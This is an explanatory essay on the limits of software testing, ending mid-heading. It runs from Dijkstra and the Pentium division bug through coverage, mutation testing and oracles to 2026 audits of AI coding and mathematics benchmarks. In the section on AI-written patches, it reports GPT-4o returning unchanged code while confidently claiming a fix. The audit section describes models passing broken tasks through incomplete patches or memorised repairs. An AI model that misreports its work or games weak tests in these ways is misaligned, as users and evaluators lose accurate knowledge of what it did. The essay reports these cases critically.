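# Why passing tests does not establish that a program or an AI model is correct

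## What a passed test does and does not show

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking the outputs. It is the usual way to find out whether software works, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use a version of it when they score a model on a set of exam questions. A passed test shows how the program behaved on the inputs tried. People generally want to know whether the program will behave correctly on inputs it has not yet received. That has to be inferred from the test results, and the inference can fail at several points.

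### Terms

A specification is a statement of what a system should do. For a program that sorts names, it might require that the output contain the same names as the input, in alphabetical order. A test case is one input together with a way to decide whether the output is acceptable, and a test suite is a finite set of test cases. The test oracle is whatever makes that decision, such as an answer key, a human judge, another program, or an assertion (a line of code that reports an error when a condition does not hold). A benchmark is a test suite that many people use to score and compare AI models. The pass rate is the fraction of test cases on which the oracle accepts the output.

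People often cite a high pass rate as evidence that a program is correct, reliable or safe, but these are different claims. A program is correct if it meets its specification on every input. It is reliable if it rarely fails in use, which can be measured by its failure probability, the chance that it fails on one input drawn from a stated source of inputs. It is safe if it does no unacceptable harm.

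Reliability, correctness and safety are different properties. A program that fails only on very rare inputs is reliable but incorrect. A railway signal that often sticks at red is unreliable, but it does not endanger the trains it stops. A correct program can still do damage, because correctness only means agreement with a specification. Wayne, in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, gives two common reasons: the specification is wrong or incomplete, or it rests on an assumption that does not hold in practice, such as that no other program is writing to the same file.

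### Dijkstra's argument and its exceptions

The classic statement of the limits of testing comes from the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing a program can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". His example was a circuit in a computer at his university that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers (a bit is a binary digit, 0 or 1). There are 2⁵⁴ such multiplications, and although each took only some tens of microseconds, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. A tester could therefore try only a sample, which might miss entire classes of critical multiplications. The circuit would perform a negligible share of the multiplications in its working life, but its users needed every one to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones they would ask for.

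Dijkstra's sentence is more absolute than his argument for it. He was writing about testing a mechanism as a black box, knowing only its inputs and outputs. He proposed looking inside the box and writing programs whose structure lets the programmer demonstrate that they are correct. Formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification, now serves the same aim. He also had large programs in mind. He reasoned that if each of N parts has a chance p of being correct, the chance that the whole program is correct is something like pᴺ. By that estimate, a program with a thousand parts, each 99.9% likely to be correct, has about a 37% chance of being correct.

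Faster machines have moved the limit a little. At a billion tests a second, the time needed to try every input looks like this:

| Input | Number of cases | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| One 32-bit number | 4.3 × 10⁹ | about 4 seconds |
| Two 27-bit numbers (Dijkstra's multiplier) | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | about 7 months |
| Two 32-bit numbers | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | about 585 years |
| Two 64-bit numbers | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²² years |

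The last row describes a circuit that divides one 64-bit number by another. Each number has 2⁶⁴ possible values, so there are 2¹²⁸ pairs to test. At a billion tests per second, this would take 3.4 × 10²⁹ seconds, or about 10²² years. Splitting the pairs among a million copies of the circuit would reduce the time to about 10¹⁶ years.

The first row is an exception to Dijkstra's sentence. Wayne points out that testing does establish correctness when there are few enough inputs to try them all. This holds only if the output depends on nothing except the input. Shirriff (2024) recounts in *Intel's $475 million error* that some early Intel 386 processors multiplied 32-bit numbers wrongly under particular combinations of temperature, voltage and clock frequency. Testing every input in a cool room could have missed that fault.

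Wayne's other main exception combines testing with proof. The tester divides the inputs into classes, proves that a program which is right for one member of a class is right for all of them, and then tests one member of each. Division is an example. Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating-point form, as a string of significant digits and an exponent that places the point, and a division circuit computes the quotient's digits from the two inputs' digits alone. A tester who has established this from the circuit's design can fix the signs and exponents and vary only the digits. For two 64-bit numbers in the standard format, that cuts the cases from 2¹²⁸ to 2¹⁰⁴, a factor of nearly 17 million. Testing them all would still take about 6 × 10¹⁴ years, so the tester needs a much stronger proof about which digits matter.

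### The Pentium division fault

Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, had a mistake of this elusive kind in its division circuit. The circuit worked much like long division on paper. At each step it used the leading bits of the divisor and the current remainder to look up the next digit of the quotient (−2, −1, 0, 1 or 2) in a table of 2,048 cells. Five cells that should have held 2 held 0. The method tolerates some imprecision in the choice of digit, but Edelman explains in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug* (1997) that it never recovers from an invalid one.

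Intel blamed a script that dropped the entries while copying the table into the chip's design. Shirriff disputes this, having read the table off the silicon under a microscope. He found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless, in a pattern that fits a mathematical mistake about where the region of 2s should end. Pratt (1995), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, had already suspected such a mistake.

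Five of the 2,048 cells were bad, but the fault did not show up within minutes because divisions do not reach all cells equally often. Edelman proves that a division can reach a bad cell only from the cell directly beneath it, and only if the divisor has six 1s in a row in particular positions. On random inputs, about one division in 9 billion went wrong. In one of the worst cases, a faulty Pentium calculated 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as 1.33374, when the correct answer is 1.33382 to five decimal places.

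Testing was poorly suited to catching this fault. Testers often try to exercise every component of a design at least once, but, as Pratt observes, nobody writes a test for a table cell that they believe no division can reach. If that belief is wrong, a fault in the cell goes untested. Large test suites built for other purposes also missed the fault. In *A Discussion of and Fix for the Pentium FDIV Bug* (archived in 2018), the makers of the mathematics program Mathematica reported that the huge set of tests they routinely ran on every version had never triggered it naturally.

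Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, made the flaw public after finding it in unrelated work. He was using several computers to add up the reciprocals of twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2). Nicely (2011) recounts in *Pentium FDIV flaw* that one of his results disagreed with a published value in June 1994. He spent the summer searching some 3,000 lines of his own code and found a real fault in his compiler, the program that translates source code for the machine, which he blamed for a while. In October, a Pentium and an older 486 processor gave different totals, and he traced the difference to a single division, 1 ÷ 824,633,702,441. He reproduced the error in other software and on other Pentiums, including one on display in an office supply store, before writing to a dozen magazines and individuals on 30 October.

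Intel's own engineers had found the fault that spring or early summer and were quietly correcting it in new chips. At first, the company offered replacements only to customers who could show they needed accurate division. In December, after weeks of bad publicity, it agreed to replace every faulty chip, and in January 1995 it announced a charge of $475 million.

Whether the chip was reliable is a separate question, and Intel and IBM gave very different answers. Intel estimated that a typical spreadsheet user would see a wrong result once in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold a competing processor, estimated once in 24 days for the same five faulty cells. Gwennap (1994), in *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, attributed the gap to different assumptions about use. Intel assumed 1,000 independent divisions a day, whereas IBM assumed 4.2 million, on numbers nearly a hundred times more likely to trigger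 the fault. Gwennap thought IBM's reasoning was clearly unsound because a spreadsheet mostly repeats the same divisions each time it recalculates. Nicely also leaned towards Intel's view, and noted that none of roughly a million other users had noticed a problem in more than a year.

But the chip did very badly on some inputs. When Pratt took whole numbers below 100, subtracted a millionth from each, and divided them, about one division in 400 was wrong by at least one part in a million. A failure probability depends on both the system and the source of its inputs, so a buyer can learn very little from it without knowing the source. Safety also depended on what people did with the quotients. The same small error might spoil one pixel in a game or, at worst, as Gwennap wrote, lead an engineer to design a part incorrectly.

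### From a pass to a claim of correctness

A claim of correctness covers every input, so a single wrong output refutes it, provided that the oracle judged that output correctly. The Pentium's wrong answer to 1 ÷ 824,633,702,441 refuted the claim that it divided correctly, however many other divisions it got right. A single pass does not prove such a claim, and even after a billion passes, a program or model could fail on the next input.

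It would be silly to conclude that passes are worth nothing. *Confidence*, a set of course notes from the University of Washington, calls Dijkstra's point "accurate, but largely immaterial", on the ground that the aim of testing is to build confidence. Wayne goes further and calls testing the more robust method, because a little of it may turn up a real bug while a little proving achieves almost nothing. Both are fair replies to anyone who would give up testing. They leave open how much confidence a given pass deserves, and that depends on assumptions which the pass itself does nothing to check:

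- The inputs were well chosen. When Nicely received a corrected chip, he tried billions of divisions with the bit patterns that he now knew to be critical. His clean result was far better evidence than the same number of random divisions.
- The outputs were rightly judged. Nicely had been checking his reciprocals against a second, more precise method, but that method leaned slightly on the same faulty circuit and was itself a little wrong.
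- There were enough tests. A million random divisions on a faulty Pentium had about one chance in 9,000 of hitting the fault. (How many tests are enough is a question for statistics.)
- The system was not fitted to the tests. A chip that stored the answers to the test divisions and looked them up would pass every one without being able to divide.
- The system behaves in use as it did under test. The 386 that multiplied properly until conditions changed did not.

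Every item in this list is harder to satisfy for an AI model than for a division circuit. A large language model, for example, receives a piece of text and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and nobody has a full specification for what it should write. Division has an exact definition, so any quotient is either right or wrong, but "a helpful answer to a medical question" has no such definition. Developers write guidelines that settle some cases and leave the rest to judgement. Strictly speaking, then, it makes no sense to call the model as a whole correct. It can be correct on narrower tasks, such as a sum or a piece of code with its own specification, but broader claims about it have to be about reliability or safety.

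The inputs are also open-ended. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, and current models accept texts thousands of times longer. Most of these texts would be gibberish, but nobody can list the ones people will type. Testers also usually can't let one input stand for a whole class, because that requires a proof that a model that answers one wording of a question correctly will do the same for the others.

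The software that runs a language model usually picks each token at random, according to probabilities that the model computes, so the same question can get a right answer on one try and a wrong one on the next. A single pass therefore does not show that the model will answer even that question correctly again, as it would for an ordinary program that always treats an input in the same way. A model that gets a certain question right nine times in ten will probably pass a single try, and has about a one in three chance of passing ten in a row.

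## Choosing the inputs: test selection, coverage and mutation testing

Nicely's clean result on the corrected Pentium was good evidence because he knew which bit patterns to try. Testers rarely know that much, so in the 1970s computer scientists looked for a general rule for choosing a finite set of test inputs that only a correct program would pass. In *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), Goodenough and Gerhart worked out what properties such a rule would need.

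### When a pass would prove correctness

Let D be the set of all inputs to a program. A test T is some subset of D, and it succeeds if the program is right on every input in T. A selection criterion C is a condition that a test may or may not meet, such as "T contains at least one negative number". Bougé (1985), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing*, writes Goodenough and Gerhart's two requirements for a criterion as formulas. In words, they are:

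- C is **reliable** for a program if all the tests that meet C have the same result. Either they all succeed or they all fail.
- C is **valid** for a program if, whenever the program is wrong on some input, at least one test that meets C fails.

("Reliable" describes the criterion here and has nothing to do with how rarely the program fails in use.)

They proved that if C is both reliable and valid, a single successful test that meets C proves the program correct. Suppose that T meets C and succeeds, but the program is wrong on some input. Because C is valid, some test T′ that meets C fails. Because C is reliable, T and T′ have the same result, so T fails too, which contradicts the assumption that it succeeded.

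The criterion "T contains every input" has both properties for every program. Only one test meets it, so tests that meet it can't give conflicting results, and that test includes any input on which the program fails. For most programs, though, nobody can run that test. Goodenough and Gerhart knew that their theorem would be useful only if testers could show that a smaller test was reliable, and two later results suggested that no general method could do this.

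The easier result to prove comes from Weyuker and Ostrand (1980), in *Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains*. For any given program, every criterion is already either reliable or valid. Two silly criteria show how little this means:

- "T is empty" is reliable for every program, because only one test meets it and that test always succeeds. It is valid only if the program is correct.
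- "T contains exactly one input" is valid for every program, because if there is a failing input, the test consisting of that input meets the criterion. It is reliable only if the program is right on all inputs or wrong on all of them.

The general proof is similar. If a criterion is not valid for a program, then the program is wrong, yet every test that meets the criterion succeeds. Those tests all have the same result, so the criterion is reliable. At least one of the two properties therefore always holds, but the tester still has to establish the other, which is the original problem again. A criterion has both properties for an incorrect program only if every test that meets it fails. To be sure of this beforehand, the tester would have to know that those tests expose whatever fault the program might have.

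Howden's result of 1976, as Zhu, Hall and May, in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (1997), summarise it, is that no computable criterion satisfies both requirements. For a test set fixed in advance, the reason is elementary. Suppose that a program should double a whole number and that the test inputs are 1, 2, 3, 50 and 1,000. This program passes:

```python
def double(x):
    if x in (1, 2, 3, 50, 1000):
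        return 2 * x
    return 2 * x + 1
```

Anyone can write such a program for any finite list of inputs, so no fixed list proves correctness for all programs.

A tester who read this code before choosing the inputs would try 4 and find the fault. But no procedure can read every program and choose a finite test whose success would prove that program correct. For any program M, we can write a program P that returns 2x + 1 if M stops within x steps and 2x otherwise. P always gives an answer, and it is correct exactly when M never stops. If such a procedure existed, running its chosen test on P would therefore show whether M ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every M.

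For a particular program, a tester may still be able to prove that a small test is enough, as with the classes of floating-point divisions that differ only in sign and exponent. Weyuker and Ostrand called such classes revealing subdomains and proposed building tests from them. Bougé points out that this turns testing into a kind of proof with two parts. The easy part is running the test cases. The other part is proving, or simply assuming, that one input represents its whole class, which no number of passing tests can establish.

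### Coverage

Researchers then turned, as Zhu and colleagues recount, from ideal criteria to usable approximations. Most of these measure coverage, the share of a program's parts that a test suite runs. Testers use the figure as a measure of a suite's thoroughness, or as a rule for stopping: when coverage reaches the target, they write no more tests. Three common versions are:

- **Statement coverage**: the share of the program's statements that run at least once.
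- **Branch coverage**: the share of decision outcomes that occur at least once. An "if" has two outcomes, so full coverage needs a test in which its condition holds and another in which it does not.
- **Path coverage**: the share of complete routes through the program, from entry to exit, that the tests follow.

Requiring full statement coverage would expose the error in the doubling program, because the five test inputs never reach its last line. The error in the function below is harder to catch. The function's comments are its specification.

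```python
def ticket_price(age, online):
    # Adults pay 20.
    # Children aged 15 or under pay 10.
    # Booking online takes 2 off an adult ticket.
    price = 20
    if age < 15:
        price = 10
    if online:
        price = price - 2
    return price
```

Two tests give full branch coverage. In one, a 10-year-old who buys at the door pays 10, and in the other, a 30-year-old who books online pays 18. Both prices are correct, and together the tests run every line and make each "if" condition both true and false. But they miss that a 10-year-old who books online pays 8 instead of 10, because neither test combines the two discounts.

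A single test with that child would also have run every line and would have found the fault, although it covers only half of the branches. So a suite that meets a stricter coverage criterion can miss a fault that a suite meeting a looser criterion finds.

Path coverage requires tests of all four combinations of child or adult with online or door, so it does catch this mistake. The programmer can repair it by changing the second "if" to "elif" (else if), so that the online discount applies only to adults. All four tests then pass and cover every path through the repaired function, but a child of exactly 15 still pays the adult price because the programmer wrote "less than 15" where the specification requires "15 or under". Many inputs can follow the same path, and the program can be right on some and wrong on others.

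Path coverage also soon becomes impractical. Thirty "if" statements in a row can have 2³⁰ paths, about a billion, and a loop adds another path for each number of times it can repeat.

None of these measures can detect missing code. If the cinema also had a discount for pensioners and the programmer forgot it, the function would have no branch for that discount, so failing to test it would not lower branch coverage. Testers can guard against this by also choosing inputs from the specification, so that each stated rule gets its own test. Zhu and colleagues report wide agreement that testing should draw on both the program and the specification. A tester who read "aged 15 or under" in the ticket function's specification would probably try 15.

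Coverage also doesn't measure whether the tests check the output. A suite that runs every line but contains no assertions has full coverage and accepts any program that doesn't crash. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026), in *ProgramBench*, found a milder form of this weakness in tests written by an AI agent (a language model that can run commands and act on the results). On average, 18.5% of the tests for a task accepted a trivially wrong dummy program. The researchers then added an automatic check for weak assertions, such as those that check only whether the program exited normally, and had the agent revise the flagged tests. The figure fell to 3.7%, and they discarded the tests that still accepted the dummy.

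We therefore need empirical evidence to tell whether coverage predicts how many faults a test suite will find. In 1997, Zhu and colleagues judged that the exact relationship between meeting a criterion and being correct or reliable was still unclear. A simple correlation is not enough, because larger suites tend both to cover more code and to find more faults. Coverage could look predictive even if only the number of tests mattered, so a fair comparison has to control for suite size.

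Low coverage is easier to interpret than high coverage, because a test cannot expose a fault in a statement that it never runs. A suite with 60% statement coverage therefore provides no evidence about what the other 40% of the statements do. High coverage shows that the tests ran most of the statements, but it proves little about whether those statements are correct.

Code coverage mostly lacks even this limited use for a language model. The software that runs the model performs much the same sequence of arithmetic operations on every text, so a single question can run nearly all of the code. Whether an answer is good or bad depends on the numbers in those operations, which code coverage does not record.

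### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures a suite by its ability to detect faults. Budd (1980), in *Mutation Analysis of Program Test Data*, credits the idea to his supervisor at Yale, Richard Lipton. It works as follows:

1. The tester starts with a program that passes its test suite.
2. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a plus sign in place of a minus sign.
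3. The tool runs the suite on each mutant. If a mutant's output differs from the original's on at least one test, the suite has detected (or "killed") it.
4. The tester sets aside equivalent mutants, whose changes make no difference on any input.
5. The mutation score is the number of detected mutants divided by the number of non-equivalent ones.

Here are six mutants of the repaired ticket function. The suite has four tests that together cover every path: a child of 10 and an adult of 30, each buying at the door and online.

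| Original code | Mutant | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `age < 15` | `age > 15` | Detected: a child at the door pays 20 |
| `price = 10` | `price = 11` | Detected: a child at the door pays 11 |
| `elif online` | `elif not online` | Detected: an adult at the door pays 18 |
| `price - 2` | `price + 2` | Detected: an adult online pays 22 |
| `price - 2` | `20 - 2` | Equivalent: the price is always 20 at this point |
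| `age < 15` | `age <= 15` | Not detected |

The suite detects four of the five non-equivalent mutants, a score of 80%. To detect the last one, the tester has to add a customer aged exactly 15. The original charges that customer 20 at the door and the mutant charges 10. The tester looks up the right price and finds that it is 10, so the mutant is correct and the original is wrong. The suite had full path coverage but missed this fault, which the tester found by trying to detect the remaining mutant.

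This example worked because the correct program happened to be among the mutants. In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) based the method on a more general assumption, the competent programmer hypothesis, which holds that a programmer who understands the task writes a program that is either correct or close to a correct one.

Given that assumption, passing can prove correctness. Suppose a program P gives the right output on every test, and a set of programs near P includes a correct program Q. Suppose also that the tests distinguish P from every program in the set that is not equivalent to P. Q also gives the right output on every test, so the tests do not distinguish P from Q. P is therefore equivalent to Q, which makes it correct. Budd and colleagues conclude that a program that passes such tests is either correct or "pathological",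 their word for a program that is not close to any correct one.

There are usually far too many nearby programs to try, because they include combinations of many small mistakes. Practical mutation testing makes only single changes and relies on a further assumption, called the coupling effect, that tests that detect all the simple faults will also detect the complex ones.

Budd and colleagues proved that the coupling effect holds for a restricted class of programs called decision tables, which list combinations of conditions and the actions to take for each. Their proof requires, among other things, that no two combinations lead to exactly the same actions. A table with n yes-or-no conditions has 2ⁿ possible inputs, but a test suite needs at most two inputs per table entry to detect every mutant and thereby establish correctness within the class.

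They also show that tests that detect every mutant can miss an error when two combinations share the same actions. In their example, two tables with four conditions agree on eight test inputs, and those eight detect every mutant of the first table, but the tables differ on another input. If the second table were the correct one, the first would get a perfect mutation score and still be wrong. Experiments are needed to determine whether the coupling effect holds for ordinary programs, and a good result for one kind of program may not carry over to another.

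Equivalent mutants cause a more practical difficulty. Budd and colleagues prove that any automatic method of generating a fully adequate suite would have to decide whether the program is equivalent to each of its neighbours, and for most programming languages no general procedure can decide that. In practice a person often has to judge whether an undetected mutant is harmless. Intel's engineers could have misjudged such a mutant. If a mutation tool had changed one of the five bad cells in the Pentium's table from 0 to 2, ordinary tests would probably not have detected the change. An engineer who believed that no division could reach the cell would then have marked the mutant as equivalent.

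Evaluators could apply mutation testing to AI models by planting known faults. For instance, they might train copies of a model to agree with users' false statements, then count how many of those copies a benchmark detects. If the benchmark misses most of them, its finding no faults in another model is weak evidence that there are none. But mutation testing assumes that competent programmers write nearly correct programs, and this assumption does not apply to AI models. Nobody writes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) line by line to meet a specification, so there is no particular reason to expect a correct model to be a small change away. Faults that arise unintentionally in training also may not resemble those an evaluator would think to plant.

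### AI-written code that passed and was wrong

Researchers can check this directly in code written by language models by taking programs that passed their tests and looking for faults, either by running more inputs or by reading the code. Liu, Xia and colleagues raised the issue in their 2023 paper on EvalPlus, *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* Thin test suites are also a problem in later benchmarks, which took tasks from real software projects. Yang and colleagues note that some of the suites in SWE-bench, a benchmark of reported problems in open-source software, do not fully check whether a solution fixes the problem.

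Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, compared test results with manual inspection. They took 212 small changes (187 bug fixes and 25 new features) from the histories of eight open-source C projects. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and two smaller models, Ministral3 and Qwen3-Coder, to make the same changes, giving each model the file, the function's name and a description of the change. If the project had a test suite and the code compiled, the researchers ran the suite. Two doctoral students also judged every patch independently, by comparing it with the human version and tracing what it would do with the relevant inputs, and they agreed on every patch.

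The results for FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing audio and video, are startling. All 56 GPT-4o patches that went through the test suite passed. The inspectors judged only 10 of GPT-4o's 75 FFmpeg patches correct, including those that never reached the suite. So at least 46 of the 56 were false passes, meaning wrong programs that the tests accepted. The same subtraction, project by project, gives a minimum for each model:

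| Model | Patches tested | Passed | Passed but judged wrong (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 143 | 124 | 69 |
| Ministral3 | 117 | 84 | 54 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 98 | 77 | 34 |

More than half of the passing patches were wrong, mainly because many of the original changes came without a new test for the bug or feature. In those cases, the suite mostly checked that the patch had not broken anything else, so it would accept a patch that did nothing. The models did submit unchanged code. In one case, GPT-4o returned three functions exactly as they were and confidently stated that it had fixed the bug.

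These rates would be a poor guide to the leading models of 2026, which are much stronger than the three in the study. The inspectors could also have made mistakes, since they read the code without proving it correct. But the weakness is in the test suites, which would be no better at detecting a stronger model's wrong patches, even if there were presumably fewer of them.

Programming contest test suites should be harder for faulty programs to pass, because organisers write hidden tests specifically to catch wrong solutions. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) checked the suites for 106 problems on AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. For each problem, an AI agent saw only the problem statement and one correct human solution, and wrote up to 50 inputs to expose faulty programs. The researchers then ran those inputs on 20,375 human-written programs that the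 site had accepted.

A program that gives an unexpected answer is not necessarily wrong, because the expected answer may be wrong or the input may be invalid. The researchers required eight accepted solutions to agree on the expected output, and used simple brute-force programs to settle disputes. A separate checking program, written from the problem statement alone, rejected any input that broke the problem's rules. For example, a crash on an empty list does not show that a program is wrong if the problem statement says the list will never be empty.

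One agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4, found 589 accepted programs that were wrong, 2.9% of those audited, in 74 of the 106 problems. Five agents together found 906, or 4.4%. People reviewed a sample of 203 findings and overturned none. The true number of faulty programs must be at least 906, since the agents can only have missed some. Across the five agents, the check on inputs led the researchers to drop 1,094 programs that had failed only on forbidden inputs.

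Xie and colleagues also examined code that several AI models wrote for 41 problems from Codeforces, another contest site. Of 1,964 attempts, 596 compiled and passed the sample tests printed with the problems. At least 63 of the 596, or 10.6%, contained logical errors that further inputs exposed. Sample tests exist mainly to illustrate a problem, so one would expect a higher rate of false passes. The result is still relevant to anyone who asks a model for code and tries it on two or three examples.

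Adding good inputs exposes faults that an existing suite misses, but the new suite misses others. On programs that AtCoder had rejected, the official suites detected 93.6% of the logical errors, and the five agents' suites detected between 91.9% and 93.2%. Random inputs did about 11 percentage points worse than the official suites. Codex's inputs had exposed 589 faulty programs that the official suites missed, but they missed 1,136 that the official suites caught.

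ProgramBench relies on AI-generated suites on a much larger scale. Yang and colleagues gave models 200 working programs and their documentation, but not their source code, and asked them to write programs that behaved identically. An agent wrote 248,853 tests by running the originals and recording what they did. It repeatedly measured statement coverage, line by line, and added tests to reach lines that had not run. In a sample of 100 programs, its suites covered an average of 79.7% of the lines, compared with 56.8% for the developers' own suites. However, many of the developers' suites were not designed to test whole programs. For 12 projects whose suites were designed to do so, the developers' suites averaged 66.1% and the agent's 62.2%.

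None of the nine models that Yang and colleagues tried passed every test for any program. A failed test is strong evidence of an error here, because the original program defines the right answer. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that passing every test would still have left some inputs untested.

The coverage figures are also for the original programs, and the models wrote quite different ones. Among solutions that passed at least three-quarters of the tests, the median length was 1,173 lines of code, compared with 3,068 for the originals. Across all runs, half of the solutions were in a different programming language from the original. A suite that runs 80% of the lines in the original may run much more or much less of its replacement, and the agent had no reason to test special cases that exist only in the replacement.

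## Judging the outputs: test oracles and faulty answer keys

Well-chosen test inputs help only if someone can decide whether each output is right. Xie and colleagues could settle disputed contest answers with simple brute-force programs, but for many programs nobody has an equivalent check. Computer scientists call the difficulty of judging outputs the oracle problem.

In *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982), Elaine Weyuker called a program non-testable if it has no oracle, or if working out the correct output is possible in theory but too difficult in practice. Many useful programs are non-testable in this sense, because people write them to find out things they don't know. When one of Nicely's results differed from a published value, he could not tell from the difference alone which number was wrong.

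An oracle can make two kinds of mistake. Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, define them precisely. Write corr(t, p) for "program p behaves correctly on test t" and o(t, p) for "the oracle accepts p's result on t". Then:

- An oracle is **complete** if corr(t, p) implies o(t, p). It accepts every correct result, so it produces no false failures.
- An oracle is **sound** if o(t, p) implies corr(t, p). It accepts only correct results, so it produces no false passes.

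An oracle that accepts only 1⅓ is incomplete if 1.3334 is accurate enough for the program's users. An oracle that accepts every output is complete, but it is useless because it never detects an error.

Passing a test shows that a program is right on that input only if the oracle is sound, which people often overlook even when they concede that testing can't cover every input. Staats and colleagues note that oracles are rarely sound, for example because they check only some of a program's outputs. Goodenough and Gerhart's theorem also assumes a sound oracle, because a test counts as successful only if its outputs really were right.

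### Kinds of oracle and their errors

| Oracle | How it works | Typical false failure | Typical false pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Compares the output with a stored answer | The output is right but in another form | The output matches a wrong key |
| Assertion | Checks a condition on the output | The condition is stricter than the specification | The condition is too weak to exclude the error |
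| Reference program | Compares the output with another program's | The reference program is wrong | Both programs share a mistake |
| Human judge | A person examines the output | The judge dislikes an unfamiliar but valid approach | The judge overlooks a subtle error |
| Model as judge | A language model examines the output | The model misses that two answers are equivalent | Length and fluency hide an error |

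Barr, Harman and colleagues' 2015 survey, *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, groups oracles by source. Testers can take an oracle from a specification or derive one from other sources, such as an earlier version of the program. They can also rely on general knowledge, for example that a program should not crash. If none of these is enough, a person has to judge the output.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) lists three ways in which benchmark questions with answer keys go wrong. The question may be ambiguous, the key may be wrong, or the grading software may reject a right answer because of its format, such as "4.00" where the key has "4". Many of the wrong keys were calculated as if a constant percentage change were a constant amount. For example, a machine that loses 10% of its value each year is worth 81% of its original price after two years, but a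 key with this mistake would give 80%.

A reference program needs to be independent of the program under test, but Nicely's second method of computing reciprocals was not. A reference program can also be wrong. ProgramBench uses the original program as the reference, so a replacement that fixed one of the original's bugs would fail any test that triggered that bug.

### Checking without knowing the answer

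Metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed in 1998, checks relations between several outputs when the tester doesn't know the right answers. Suppose a program finds the length of the shortest walking route between two places in a city. The tester doesn't know the right length for any pair of places, but knows that the route from A to B should be as long as the route from B to A. If the program returns 5.2 km one way and 5.4 km the other, at least one answer is wrong.

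The tester can add a second relation, that going from A to B through C is never shorter than the shortest route from A to B. However, a program that ignored the streets and returned straight-line distances would satisfy both relations on every input and be wrong on nearly all of them. The tester can also choose a relation that doesn't always hold. For driving, the first relation would produce false failures, because one-way streets can make the route from A to B differ in length from the route back.

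Evaluators can catch some of a language model's mistakes without knowing the right answers, by rewording a question and checking whether the model's answer changes. If it does, at least one of the answers is wrong. A model that gives the same wrong answer to every wording still passes this check.

### Audits of AI benchmarks

In 2026, several organisations checked the oracles of prominent AI benchmarks and found a surprising number of errors. In SWE-bench, a model receives a bug report and the unrepaired code, and has to write a patch that passes hidden tests. Some of these tests fail on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed, and others check that the patch has not broken anything else.

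OpenAI built a cleaner version, SWE-bench Verified, in 2024. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and 500 problems made it into the new set. Even so, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems that the company re-examined. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked any fault they reported. The faults were of these kinds:

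- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the problem description. A patch that fixed the bug without defining a function of that name crashed the tests.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had repaired three.
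- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

OpenAI summarises all of these as tests that reject correct solutions, although the detailed findings also count faulty descriptions. More importantly, OpenAI chose the 138 problems because its o3 model had not consistently solved them in 64 attempts, so they were not a random sample, and a broken test is one reason a model might keep failing. The 82 faulty problems are about 16% of the full benchmark. That would be the overall rate if the other 362 problems were all sound, but OpenAI did not check those in this audit.

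OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then audited that benchmark too. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final judgement, which identified 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, five engineers checked each flagged task and found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks in the same depth, so these counts exclude any broken tasks that the filter missed. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

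Models had meanwhile reached a pass rate of 80.3% on the same 731 tasks. If the engineers were right, only 65.9% of the tasks were sound, so at least 14 percentage points of that score came from broken tasks. Even by the agents' lower count, the minimum was nearly 8 points. A model can pass a broken task by guessing an unstated requirement, by reproducing the original repair from its training data, or by submitting an incomplete patch that the tests are too weak to catch.

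The oracle for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a script that compares the model's answer with a stored one. When the benchmark launched, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

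Expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem before the second reviews began, so the early estimate was not careless. But a typical problem takes a specialist hours to solve, and a reviewer who does not solve it independently can easily miss a small error in the solution. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical, and reports that after the corrections every model's score rose while the rankings stayed similar. The old version therefore ranked the models' mathematical ability fairly well but underestimated how good each one was.

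### Why faulty keys matter more for better models

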